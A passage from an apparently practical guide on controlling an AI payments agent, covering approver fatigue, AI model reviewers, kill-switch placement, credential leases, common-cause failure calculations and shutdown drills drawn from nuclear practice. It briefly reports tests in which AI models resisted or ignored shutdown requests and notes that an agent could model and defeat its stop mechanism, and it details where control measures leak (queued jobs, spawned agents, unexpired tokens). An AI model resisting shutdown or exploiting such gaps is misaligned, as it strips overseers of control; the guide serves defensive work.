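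The code may simply have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly and do not claim to have established the cause. They found that the typical size of a submission had not fallen, and that approval of code written by people declined in the same projects. The drop in comments was concentrated among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours in the later period, which may mean that reviewers had a growing backlog.

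*Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Some users let the agent act without asking for approval, as in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

Turning on automatic approval does not always mean that people have stopped paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. It also cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. An approver's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have checked anything.

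None of these studies measured pairs of people who approve separately. They show how weak a check one approver can become, but the benefit of adding a second approver is still only an estimate, which depends on how independent the two people are.

### Whether a second AI model can replace a person

In Anthropic's experiment, the model did much better than the people, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Given these results and the model's lower cost, a company could reasonably question paying for a second approver.

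In the same figures, the testers added little to the model. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. Together, the model and the testers blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the model alone. The two checks tended to fail together, perhaps because the commands that got past the model were harder for anyone to recognise.

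The model did worse on real actions. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which the coding agent had gone further than the user wanted, although with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat one earlier approval as permission for a similar action later. A payments model could similarly accept a fraudulent change to a supplier's account because an earlier change was genuine.

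The model mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate it would stop eight of the payments agent's 2,000 daily payments. But these results come from coding, and a model that recognises a destructive command may be much worse at recognising a forged invoice. Apollo Research also tested the coding model with artificial attacks designed to defeat it. After Anthropic strengthened the model, it still missed 7% of them, down from 12%.

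A model reviewer also differs in principle from a second human approver. AC-3(2) requires two authorised individuals, and Article 14(5) requires two natural persons. A model can't phone a supplier to check a doubtful request unless someone gives it that power, and nobody can hold it responsible for a bad decision. It may also miss the same problems as the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and earlier described the model as "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review.

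A model is more useful as an extra check before the two people review a payment. In the invented company, the model examines all 2,000 payments and can hold any of them, but it can't approve any of the 60 that need two people. The approvers don't see its result, because seeing that it had passed a payment would encourage them to do the same. The company would get consistent checks on routine payments and still have two people review the risky ones.

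### Keeping the approvers attentive

The company can start by giving each person fewer requests to approve. If 60 requests a day each need two approvals, people must make 120 decisions. Split among six people, that is 20 decisions each, or 80 minutes of work. Anthropic's testers caught more early in a session, which supports this remedy, although the experiment did not directly test a lighter workload.

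Reviewers may also pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Users may read plans more carefully, or they may treat them as drafts to improve. For the payments agent, a plan would be the day's list of proposed payments. A manager could question that list, but approving it would not lock in the account number for each payment, so risky payments would still need individual approval.

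Other remedies have less evidence behind them.

| Remedy | Evidence for it | What the invented company does |
|---|---|---|
| Show the effect of an action and whether it is reversible | Uninformative prompts appear in reports of problems, but the fix is only a suggestion | Puts both at the top of the screen |
| Rotate approvers | NIST suggests it against collusion, and Yu and colleagues against habit, without a test | Picks pairs at random |
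| Examine long runs of approvals | Yu and colleagues suggest it, without a test | Has a third person recheck one request after 40 approvals in a row |
| Show approvers their own record | Yu and colleagues suggest it, without a test | Sends each person a monthly summary, including errors found later |

Since the evidence is thin, the company should test its own approvers. It can plant false requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did, and set the payment gateway to refuse them even if both people approve. Approvers should know that the company does this but not when.

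Two planted requests a week would give about 100 in a year. If each approver missed 20 of them and the two decided independently, about four should get past both. If 12 did, something would be making their errors coincide. The company could then check whether the approvers were talking before they decided or relying on the same document, and change the procedure.

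## Working out what a kill switch has to stop

Two-person approval covers only about 3% of the payments agent's work, so staff may not notice a fault until money has begun to leave the company. Suppose an engineer at the fictional company sees the agent paying false invoices and ends its program. This stops the agent from preparing new payments, but the payment gateway may still hold hundreds that it prepared earlier, and the bank may be processing others.

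### Six places to halt an agent

The times in this table are typical. They depend on how a company has set up its systems, so each company should measure its own.

| Where to cut | What stops | How fast | What may keep running | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process (its running program) | New requests to the model and tools | Seconds | Queued payments, and other programs or agents it started | Very little |
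| Its credentials | Access to accounts that check them | Seconds to hours | Logins that are already open | Anything else that uses the same credentials |
| The gateway to its tools | Every action that passes through the gateway | At the next request | Actions by any other route | Other agents, if the gateway cannot block one alone |
| Its network connections | Contact with the bank and other outside systems | Seconds, or longer for open connections | Work on the same machine | Logs and alerts that use the same network |
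| Its access to the model | New decisions | After the current reply | Actions the model has already requested | Other software that shares the model account |
| The machines it runs on | Everything on those machines | Seconds to minutes | Copies elsewhere, and work already sent out | Unrelated software on the same machines |

Ending an agent's process may stop it only temporarily. Companies often run important software under a supervisor program that restarts it after a crash, and the supervisor may treat a deliberate stop as a crash. In that case, staff have to disable the supervisor before they end the process.

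The gateway is the best place to halt the payments agent because it holds the only credential the bank accepts. One setting can block every payment while the agent continues its read-only work. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that the joint guidance of May 2026 calls for a central policy decision point for every agent action. Staff could also use such a point to stop an agent. The article describes a commercial gateway whose 72 security claims were evaluated by the security firm NCC Group, which found none unmet and one area of doubt. The evaluation is useful evidence about the product, but a customer's agents may still have another route to the bank.

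A network block should close open connections as well as refuse new ones, because some firewalls check a connection only when it starts. Similarly, cutting access to the model doesn't stop the agent if the harness switches automatically to a backup model.

The model's developer can't do this job for the company. A Gulf News opinion article on kill switches points out that a provider can't control copies of its system that others run independently. The article also mentions that California's governor has asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models. Even a perfect shutoff of that kind would not affect the invented company's payment queue.

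Switching off the machine stops the most, but it also erases the machine's working memory, which may hold the only record of what the agent was doing. Disconnecting the machine from the network preserves that record. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA that can quarantine an agent from separate hardware if it tries to leave its sandbox. Because the hardware is separate, a fault on the agent's machine should be less likely to disable the stop. The paper's source is NVIDIA's press release, so this is the seller's description rather than a test result.

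### The NCSC's advice on pulling the plug

In its interim advice of 20 August 2026, the NCSC wrote that an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug' and halt autonomous AI agent activity immediately", as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Because ending the AI process may not be enough, the NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agent and its model.

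Mascellino adds that the NCSC advises organisations to separate the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible. Separation also allows a more precise stop, because staff can disconnect the model without shutting down the logs.

The NCSC grades network restrictions on a four-level scale, from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally hosted model. The highest level contains an agent well, but it leaves staff no outside connection to cut, so they would have to stop the local model or the machine. A similar scale for computers runs from a machine shared with other work to dedicated hardware, which staff can switch off without disrupting anything else.

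Other parts of the advice would help people notice a fault sooner. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to analyse an agent's activity in near real time. It also wants them to make that activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by adding identifying information to the agent's messages, so that a supplier that receives a strange request would know whom to contact.

In October, the UK's AI minister said the government would develop ways to respond to incidents involving agents, including how to contain them (Professional Security, *Minister on AI, comment*, 2026). The promised formal guidance does not appear to have replaced the August advice by late November. Biometric Update still called the August advice interim that month. The NCSC's advice of 24 November deals with attackers' AI tools (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*).

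Press accounts of the August advice mention no time limit for a halt and no procedure for work already under way. Companies will have to decide both themselves.

### Work that continues after the agent stops

**Agents started by other agents.** The payments agent cannot create other agents, but some agents can. Each new agent may have its own credential and run on a different machine, so it can keep working after its parent stops. The gateway should keep a list of these agents, since the parent's own list may be incomplete. In an emergency, staff should block the creation of new agents before they halt the existing ones. Otherwise, the parent may replace each agent they stop.

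Expiring permissions are a useful backup. A company could make each new agent's permission expire after five minutes unless the gateway renews it, and have the gateway stop all renewals when someone halts the parent. Even an agent that staff had forgotten about would then lose its permission within five minutes.

This works only for agents the company controls. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can act unilaterally across a system when it governs every agent in it, but loses that ability when other organisations' agents take part. If the payments agent asked a supplier's agent to correct an invoice, the company could stop its own agent and ignore the reply, but it would have to ask the supplier to stop the supplier's agent. The contract should therefore name someone at the supplier who can stop that agent at any hour.

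**Queued jobs.** Suppose the agent prepares a day's 2,000 payments at 8:00 and the gateway releases 20 a minute. If an engineer ends the agent's process at 8:30, the gateway will have sent 600 payments and will still hold 1,400, worth about €2.1 million at the average of €1,500 each. The gateway will keep sending them for another 70 minutes unless the kill switch also stops the queue.

As with approvals, the gateway should check for a halt immediately before releasing each payment. Staff should freeze the queue rather than delete it, because it is evidence and most of the payments may be genuine. Scheduled tasks need the same check, or a job set for 2:00 could restart the agent overnight.

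Using a hypothetical payment case, Gulf News notes that stopping an agent may not cancel payment instructions the agent has already sent. The business has to find out whether each payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. A payment dated for tomorrow may be easy to cancel, but an instant transfer usually arrives within seconds, after which the company can generally only ask for the money back.

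If the agent stops just after sending a payment, the bank's reply may never reach the company's records. A clerk who assumes the payment failed may send it again and pay the supplier twice. If every payment has a unique reference, the clerk can first ask the bank whether it went through.

Stopping an agent does not correct the records it has altered. Once stopped, the payments agent can no longer change suppliers' bank details, but any wrong account it entered earlier is still on file, and a clerk paying an invoice by hand would use it.

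Unfinished work can also be waiting in another organisation's system. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that, during its tests, a human maintainer caught malicious code from an agent and refused to approve it. Switching off the agent would not have withdrawn the code.

A credential can keep working after it is cancelled. Some systems check each credential with the issuer at every request, so they refuse it as soon as it is cancelled. Others accept a signed token that contains its own expiry time. They check the signature and the time without contacting the issuer, so a cancelled token works until it expires. If a token lasts an hour and staff cancel it after ten minutes, it could remain usable for another 50. A five-minute token would remain usable for less than five minutes after cancellation.

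According to Turner, the NCSC recommends giving tokens the shortest viable lifetime where possible. A short lifetime achieves little if the agent can keep renewing its token, so staff must also cancel whatever it uses for renewals. The NCSC's list of credentials an agent might hold includes API keys (passwords for software), OAuth grants (permission to use an account without its password), SSH keys (for logging in to other machines) and sessions that are already open. Cancelling one of these may leave the rest working.

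The NCSC also suggests a proxy, a program between the agent and other systems that adds the credential to each request without showing it to the agent. Staff can then stop the proxy, and the agent has no copy of the credential to use elsewhere. The payment gateway already handles the bank credential this way.

### The safe state

An agent can be off without having reached the safe state, in which neither it nor the work it had begun can do further harm. The invented company considers the payments agent safe only when:

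- the agent and everything it started have stopped, and nothing will restart them
- the gateway refuses the agent's requests, and its credentials do not work anywhere else
- staff have frozen the payment queue and any scheduled tasks
- staff know the status of every payment since the fault began, and have asked the bank to stop or recall the doubtful ones
- staff have marked every supplier record the agent changed, so that nobody uses it before someone checks it.

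Staff might freeze the queue within a minute, but tracing every payment could take days. During that time the company has contained the fault but not reached the safe state. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make the problem look over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

A halt can also cause harm if it lasts too long. Unpaid suppliers may stop delivering, so the company needs a way to make urgent payments without the agent. For repetitive tasks, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider other solutions, which may carry less risk than an agent. If the company paid its rent by standing order, for example, halting the agent would not interrupt the rent payments.

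For some agents, stopping is dangerous from the start. An agent that controls the cooling in a food warehouse can't simply leave the equipment as it is. Its safe state might be a fixed temperature maintained by an ordinary thermostat.

### Immediate cut, orderly wind-down and held pause

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories according to what happens to the power that drives the moving parts. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of that power is its ability to use its delegated authority.

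| Category | What happens to a machine | Equivalent for an agent | When the invented company uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its power goes off at once, and it may coast to a halt | **Immediate cut:** the agent loses all access at once | Money may be going to the wrong accounts |
| 1 | It stops under control, and then its power goes off | **Orderly wind-down:** the current step finishes, no new one starts, and then the agent loses its access | A half-finished change would do more harm than a short delay |
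| 2 | It stops under control, but its power stays on | **Held pause:** the agent takes no action but keeps its access | Someone needs to check a doubtful invoice |

The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. A machine that still has power could move again because of a fault. Similarly, a paused agent that still has valid credentials could make another payment. Pausing an agent without revoking its credentials is therefore suitable for a brief check but not for an emergency. The standard was written for machines, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

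Like any kill switch, an orderly wind-down should not depend on the agent's cooperation. The agent may lose an instruction to finish and stop. Turner reports the NCSC's warning that an agent on a long task may lose important constraints when its software compresses earlier text. In the invented company, the gateway carries out the wind-down itself. It finishes the payment in progress, refuses any others and cuts off the agent after 60 seconds, whether or not the work is complete.

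### When an abrupt stop does harm

Cutting off an agent immediately can leave a task half done. The bank might have paid 20 invoices that the accounting system still lists as unpaid, and a clerk might pay them again. At the average invoice size, the duplicates would cost €30,000, which the company would have a good chance of recovering from suppliers it knows.

Delay could cost much more. At its limits of 20 payments a minute and €10,000 a payment, the agent can send €200,000 a minute, so it could send €30,000 to the wrong accounts in nine seconds. If staff suspect the agent is paying the wrong accounts, they should cut it off and deal with any duplicates afterwards.

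For other kinds of work, an orderly wind-down may be better. An agent stopped while moving customer records might have deleted some from the old database but not yet written them to the new one. An agent stopped while updating 50 servers might leave half of them unable to communicate with the rest. Allowing an extra minute to finish or reverse the step could prevent more harm than it causes. Builders can make an immediate stop less damaging by dividing the work into small steps that either finish completely or change nothing.

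The company can also reduce an agent's permissions in stages.

| Stage (invented) | What the payments agent may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Pay within its usual limits |
| Restricted | Pay up to €2,000 to accounts it has paid before |
| Propose only | Prepare payments for people to approve, most urgent first |
| Read only | Read invoices and answer questions |
| Off | Nothing |

The main argument for stopping an agent in stages is that staff may hesitate to halt every supplier payment over one doubtful alert, and the agent keeps paying while they hesitate. Restricting the agent is an easier decision because a false alert would then only delay some payments. Staff can also investigate while routine work continues.

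The stages also have disadvantages. Each one needs its own tests, and staff may choose a mild restriction for a serious fault because it causes less trouble. Even at the restricted stage, the agent could send €40,000 a minute. The company therefore uses the intermediate stages only when staff know which permission is causing the problem. Otherwise, they turn the agent off.

### How much the company could lose before the agent stops

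The largest possible loss depends on how fast the agent can pay and how long it continues after the fault begins:

*maximum loss = payment rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)*

At €200,000 a minute, a 30-minute delay could cost €6 million, as much as the agent normally pays in two days. A delay that long is plausible. According to Gulf News, OpenAI says that when staff are paged about one of its most severe monitoring alerts, they should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That period does not include any time before the alert.

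The €6 million is a worst case in which every payment is wrong and is for the full €10,000, the other safeguards fail, and the company has enough money in its account. If approval of payments above €8,000 still worked, the agent could send at most €160,000 a minute without approval, or €4.8 million in 30 minutes.

The company now adds a cap of €500,000 in any hour, which the gateway enforces. At its top rate the agent would reach the cap in two and a half minutes, so a fault lasting 30 minutes could cost no more than €500,000.

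| Time until staff stop the agent | Maximum loss without a cap | With a cap that lets payments resume automatically | With a cap that halts the agent until people release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | €200,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| 10 minutes | €2 million | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| 30 minutes | €6 million | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| 90 minutes | €18 million | €1 million | €500,000 |

For a fault this fast, the cap matters more than the speed of the switch. Stopping the agent in 15 minutes instead of 30 would save up to €3 million without a cap but nothing with one, because the gateway would have started refusing payments long before then. To limit the loss to the same amount without a cap, staff would have to notice the fault and stop the agent within two and a half minutes, at any time of day or night.

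If the cap let payments resume automatically, the agent could send another €500,000 every hour, or about €31 million over an unattended weekend of 62 hours. The invented company's gateway therefore halts the agent at the cap until people release it. The cap applies to any period of 60 minutes rather than to each hour on the clock. Otherwise the agent could send €1 million in five minutes, half just before 11:00 and half just after. The gateway also counts each payment toward the cap when sending it, because waiting for the bank's confirmation would let more money leave.

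A cap delays some genuine payments. The agent usually pays about €375,000 an hour over an eight-hour day, which is below the cap. But the company's busiest day has 3,500 payments, worth €5.25 million at the average size, and these would take at least ten and a half hours. The finance director and a member of the risk team can raise the cap for that day. At night, when fewer people are watching, the company lowers it to €50,000. Turner reports that the NCSC gives similar advice about supervision, saying organisations may want to begin experiments during office hours and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

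The payments agent needs both a cap and a kill switch. The cap limits how much money can leave in an hour, and the switch can stop a fault that never reaches the cap. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own legal and technical system, argue that a responsible director could not authorise an agent without measures that limit its authority and let the organisation revoke it.

For example, if the agent kept paying at its usual pace but sent one payment in ten to the wrong account, the company would lose about €300,000 a day, or €3 million in ten working days, without triggering the cap. The loss would depend mainly on how soon someone noticed. Comparing the company's payments with suppliers' statements each week could reveal the fault sooner. A cap in euros also doesn't limit how many emails the agent sends or how many changes it makes to records, so these need separate limits.

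## Building two separate kill switches and testing them

Suppose a company gives its staff two ways to stop its payments agent: a button on the finance team's dashboard and a command that engineers can type. Both send the same instruction to the payment gateway. If the gateway's software freezes, neither will work, so the company has only one kill switch.

This is a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, splits the cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the original fault, such as a bad software update. The coupling factor is whatever exposes both safeguards to that fault, such as running the same software. A company can remove many coupling factors, even though it can't prevent every fault.

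Neither switch should be part of the software that runs the agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the built-in stop functions of six widely used agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevented further actions. The switches also must not rely on the agent's cooperation. In tests, some AI models have interfered with shutdown or kept working after a request to stop, and none of the seven examined in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) complied every time.

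### What the switches must not share

The invented company builds a credential switch, which revokes the agent's credentials, and a bank switch, which makes the bank refuse the agent's payments. The table lists six things the switches must not share.

| Not to be shared | How one fault could disable both | The credential switch uses | The bank switch uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | An expired login locks staff out | A company login | A security device issued by the bank |
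| Network | An outage cuts staff off | The company network | A mobile phone on a public network |
| Cloud account | The provider suspends the account | The company's cloud account | The bank's own systems |
| Supplier | The supplier has an outage or goes out of business | The supplier of the company's identity service, which issues and cancels credentials | The bank |
| Administrators | One person makes a mistake or acts dishonestly | The company's security team | Bank staff |
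| Software | One update contains a fault | The identity service and the gateway | The bank's payment system |

Some couplings are hard to see. According to a handbook for risk analysts from the US nuclear regulator, components from different manufacturers can have the same design. The handbook also mentions a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, even though they had different power sources. Similarly, two security products from different companies may run on the same cloud provider or send staff to the same sign-in page.

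One way to find such couplings is to draw each switch's route from the alarm to the refused payment and mark everything that appears on both. In the invented company, this exercise shows that staff keep the bank's emergency number only on the intranet. A network failure would therefore disable the bank switch as well, so they print the number on a card.

Separation also has drawbacks. Rausand and Lundteigen report that some industries avoid mixing different kinds of equipment because it adds complexity and can lead to maintenance errors. Staff who must learn two procedures may forget the one they use less. The extra work is worthwhile for an agent that pays out €3 million a day. For a lower-tier agent, one well-tested switch may be better than two neglected ones.

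### How the pair works

When someone uses the credential switch, the identity service cancels every credential the agent holds. It also cancels the gateway's permission to send the agent's payments, which stops the queue. Zhu and Wang compared similar methods in a small simulation (*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, 2026). A scheduled action still went through when they only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority behind it. It failed when they also put a barrier at the point where the action would take effect. The gateway's check before each payment is such a barrier.

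To prepare the bank switch, the company moves the agent's payments to a bank account that nothing else uses, so that blocking the account will not stop salaries or urgent invoices. To use the switch, staff phone a dedicated line at the bank and identify themselves with the bank's security device. The bank then refuses every outgoing payment from that account, including those scheduled for a later date.

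The bank also blocks the account automatically if more than €600,000 (an invented figure) leaves it in any hour. The gateway already halts the agent at €500,000, so the bank's limit should take effect only if the gateway fails. If the company changes one limit, it has to change the other too.

Not every bank will offer such an arrangement, so the company should ask before it launches the agent. The agreement should state how quickly the bank will act and who bears the loss if a payment leaves after the company has asked for a block. Similarly, in Blycha and colleagues' scheme, the document that revokes an agent's legal authority also settles the legal position of its earlier actions and of anything it attempts afterwards, whichever technical control stopped the agent.

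The bank switch does less than the credential switch. It stops payments, but the agent could still read invoices and prepare new requests. This is acceptable while paying is the agent's only dangerous power. If the company lets the agent change suppliers' bank details again, it will need a second way to block those changes, such as having the accounting system's vendor lock the records.

### Permission that lapses unless the company renews it

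An ordinary kill switch fails if its message does not get through. A lease, which is a permission that soon expires, avoids this problem because payments stop unless it is renewed. In the invented company, the gateway can send the agent's payments only while it holds a valid lease, which lasts five minutes. A renewal service extends the lease every minute, as long as nobody has ordered a halt and the monitoring system is working.

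The credential switch cancels the permission immediately and stops the renewals. If the cancellation never reaches the gateway, the permission still expires within five minutes, so a broken connection halts the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, describes a similar design for agents started by other agents.

The disadvantage is that the agent also halts when the renewal service fails by accident. A permission that expires sooner limits the damage from a real fault but causes more accidental halts.

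| How long each permission lasts | Most the agent could send if the cancellation fails | The same without the hourly cap | Accidental halts a year (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | €200,000 | €200,000 | 20 |
| 5 minutes | €500,000 | €1 million | 4 |
| 60 minutes | €500,000 | €12 million | 1 |

If each accidental halt lasts an hour, it delays about 250 payments worth €375,000 in total. With five-minute permissions, this happens four times a year, and the company loses time but no money. With one-minute permissions, it would happen 20 times a year, and staff might respond by making each permission last a whole day, which would largely defeat the purpose of having permissions expire.

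A spare renewal service would make accidental halts rarer, but staff would then have to stop both services, because either one could keep extending the agent's permission. If several agents depended on a single service, its failure would halt them all.

The service must also confirm that the monitoring works before it renews the permission. If it renews the permission automatically, a lapse shows only that the service has stopped. If the agent can renew its own permission, the arrangement gives no protection.

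### Two nuclear precedents

Nuclear regulators have long had to plan for shutdown systems that fail. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* (10 CFR 50.62) covers a foreseeable disturbance followed by a failure of the reactor's automatic emergency shutdown, or scram.

The rule dates from 1984. NRC staff had earlier estimated that such failures with potentially serious consequences would occur about twice in every 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and recommended a target of once in a million years. The staff had considered a second, separate shutdown system but reported that nobody had proposed a completely acceptable design, and they recommended equipment to limit the consequences instead.

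The final rule includes both approaches. Every pressurised water reactor must have separate equipment to start a backup water supply and stop the turbine. Those made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second system for cutting power to the control rods. Boiling water reactors need an alternative way to insert the rods and a system that injects a boron solution. In the payments company, the hourly cap limits the consequences, as the backup water and turbine equipment does, and the bank switch is like the second shutdown system.

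For several of these systems, the rule requires independence "from sensor output to the final actuation device". For the payments agent, this means separate routes from the alarm to the refused payment. But the rule does not require separate sensors, because the independence starts at the sensor's output. If both kill switches depended on an alarm that read the agent's log, a fault in the log could leave staff unaware that they needed to use either switch, even though both worked.

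Canada's CANDU reactors separate the sensors too. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission says every nuclear power reactor in the country has two independent, fast-acting and equally effective shutdown systems. One drops rods into the reactor, and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Each has its own sensors, logic and moving parts, according to nuclearfaq.ca. Different teams programmed the two systems in different languages, according to the lecture slides *CANDU Safety* (1999).

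Koclas explains in *Reactor Control and Simulation* that each shutdown system must be able to stop the reaction alone in any accident, without help from the system that normally controls the reactor. Safety analysts must also assume that part of the shutdown system is broken. For the rods, they assume that the two most effective of 28 do not drop, and for the liquid, that the most effective of six injection lines does not work.

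The invented company can copy both ideas. The bank itself counts the money leaving the account, so its alarm does not depend on the company's logs. When the company tests the credential switch, it assumes that one person on duty cannot log in and that one copy of the identity service is down.

A shutdown can also remove something people need. Some early CANDU reactors stopped by draining the heavy water that surrounded the fuel channels. *Safety Systems* calls this method highly reliable, but it was slower than rods in larger reactors and removed water that could have been useful in an emergency. A kill switch that also turned off the payment records would have a similar fault.

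The comparison with reactors is limited because, Perez argues, an AI system may be able to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it, unlike ordinary engineered systems. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore calls for shutdown controls that agents cannot modify. At the payments company, the agent's credentials should not give access to the identity service's controls, the renewal service or the procedure for contacting the bank.

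### How much a second switch helps

If each switch fails 5% of the time when staff need it, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. In 10,000 emergencies, a single switch would fail about 500 times, while both would fail together about 25 times.

Even a small overlap makes a large difference. Engineers often estimate it with the beta-factor model, which the NRC considers useful when information about shared failures is limited. Let *Q* be the chance that one switch fails, and let *β* be the share of its failures that also disable the other switch. The pair fails if there is a shared failure or if both switches happen to fail separately:

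*chance that both fail ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²*

If each switch fails 5% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, a shared failure disables both switches 0.5% of the time (10% × 5%). Separate failures coincide about 0.2% of the time (4.5% × 4.5%). Both switches therefore fail together about 0.7% of the time, nearly three times the 0.25% for independent switches.

| Share of failures that disable both | Chance that both switches fail |
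|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.30% |
| 5% | 0.48% |
| 10% | 0.70% |
| 30% | 1.6% |
| All | 5% |

Nobody appears to have measured this share for AI agents' kill switches. For industrial safety equipment, Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508 gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the electronic logic and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final moving parts. An older checklist gives 30% for the worst designs. Experts chose the scores used in these checklists, and Rausand and Lundteigen call those in IEC 61508 "a bit arbitrary". A tenth is therefore a reasonable assumption for planning, but not a prediction.

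If the same shared faults disabled all three switches, adding a third would lower the chance of total failure only from 0.70% to about 0.51%. Removing a coupling between the first two could lower it more, because shared faults already cause most of the pair's failures. Designers of CANDU reactors similarly aimed to give each shutdown system two different signals for detecting each accident. The lecture notes *Shutdown Systems* (2009) conclude that the extra signal added little safety.

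Like the earlier sampling calculations, these do not cover deliberate attacks, since a capable attacker would look for whatever the switches share.

### Why either switch should be enough

The company could require both switches to act before the agent stops. This would reduce false stops, but the agent would keep running if either switch failed. The chance of failure would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, nearly twice the 5% for a single switch.

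Suppose each switch also has an automatic alarm that goes off by mistake on 1% of the company's 250 working days. The table assumes that all failures and false alarms are independent.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Fails when needed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 5% | 2.5 a year |
| Either of two is enough | 0.25% | About 5 a year |
| Both of two must act | 9.75% | About 1 in 40 years |
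| Any two of three must act | 0.7% | About 1 in 13 years |

False stops can do harm. CSA Group's *Requirements for the Shutdown Systems of CANDU Nuclear Power Plants* (1980), a Canadian standard since withdrawn, recognised that repeated unnecessary shutdowns stress the plant and might cause parts to fail earlier. In a company, false stops delay payments to suppliers and may tempt staff to disconnect the alarm. But a false stop usually delays the payments company by some hours, while a failure to stop could cost it hundreds of thousands of euros, so either switch alone should be enough to stop this agent.

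The last row of the table suggests a way to reduce false stops without weakening the switches. According to nuclearfaq.ca, each CANDU safety system has three sensor circuits, and two must agree to trigger it. The company can similarly use three alarms for the credential switch, based on the total paid, the number of duplicate invoices and complaints from suppliers. The switch acts automatically only if at least two of these alarms go off, but a person can use it at any time.

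An agent that is stopped by a message is also prone to false stops. In one test by Biyani and colleagues, a model obeyed 26 of 32 stop requests from an unauthorised source. The identity service and the bank can check who sent a request and reject unauthorised ones.

### How often to test the switches

A kill switch can break without anyone noticing until somebody tries it. A certificate might expire, the bank might change its phone number, or an engineer might rename an account.

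If staff test a switch at regular intervals, a fault will on average have existed for half an interval when they find it. Let *λ* be the number of hidden faults a year and *τ* the interval between tests in years. Then:

*share of time that the switch is broken ≈ λτ ÷ 2*

If a kill switch develops a hidden fault once every five years on average (0.2 a year), yearly tests leave it broken about 10% of the time (0.2 × 1 ÷ 2). Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.8% (0.2 × 1/12 ÷ 2).

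For a pair tested on the same day, Rausand and Lundteigen give this formula:

*share of time that both are broken ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2*

The table uses 0.2 faults a year for each switch and again assumes that a tenth of them are shared.

| Time between tests | One switch broken | Both switches broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 2.1% |
| 6 months | 5% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 2.5% | 0.3% |
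| 1 month | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The six-month row matches the 5% failure rate in the earlier example, but the pair fails slightly more often than the 0.7% calculated there. Each switch is most likely to be broken just before its next test, and here those periods coincide. The company can avoid this by testing each switch monthly, with the two tests two weeks apart. If one test finds a fault, staff check the other switch the same day, which roughly halves the time that a shared fault stays hidden.

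Monthly testing is enough for the payments agent. Weekly tests would reduce the risk further, but each test briefly interrupts payments, and someone might forget to reconnect something afterwards. The formulas assume that every test finds every fault, that staff repair faults immediately and that the tests cause no faults, so the real figures will be somewhat worse.

The rate of 0.2 faults a year is invented, and a company would need years to measure its own. By the earlier method, 12 clean monthly tests can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 22%. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 clean tests, or nearly five years of monthly testing.

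### Running a drill

A monthly test checks the equipment, while a drill also checks whether people notice a fault, decide to stop the agent and know how to do it. The invented company holds a drill every three months and alternates between the two switches. Using both in one drill would hide the failure of one, because the other would still stop the payments.

Someone from the risk team organises the drill without telling the staff on duty when it will happen. The organiser creates a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the company. Weeks before the drill, two people approve the account in the usual way so that the approval rule will not hold the payments. On the day, the organiser adds hundreds of duplicate €1 invoices to the ordinary queue. The agent starts to pay them, and the organiser records what happens.

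| Measure | When it starts | When it ends | Result (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | The first duplicate payment | Someone responds to the alarm | 9 minutes |
| Time to decide | Someone responds to the alarm | Someone orders a stop | 12 minutes |
| Time to halt | The order | The switch reports success | 1 minute |
| Actions after the halt | The switch reports success | The end of the next working day | 14 payments |

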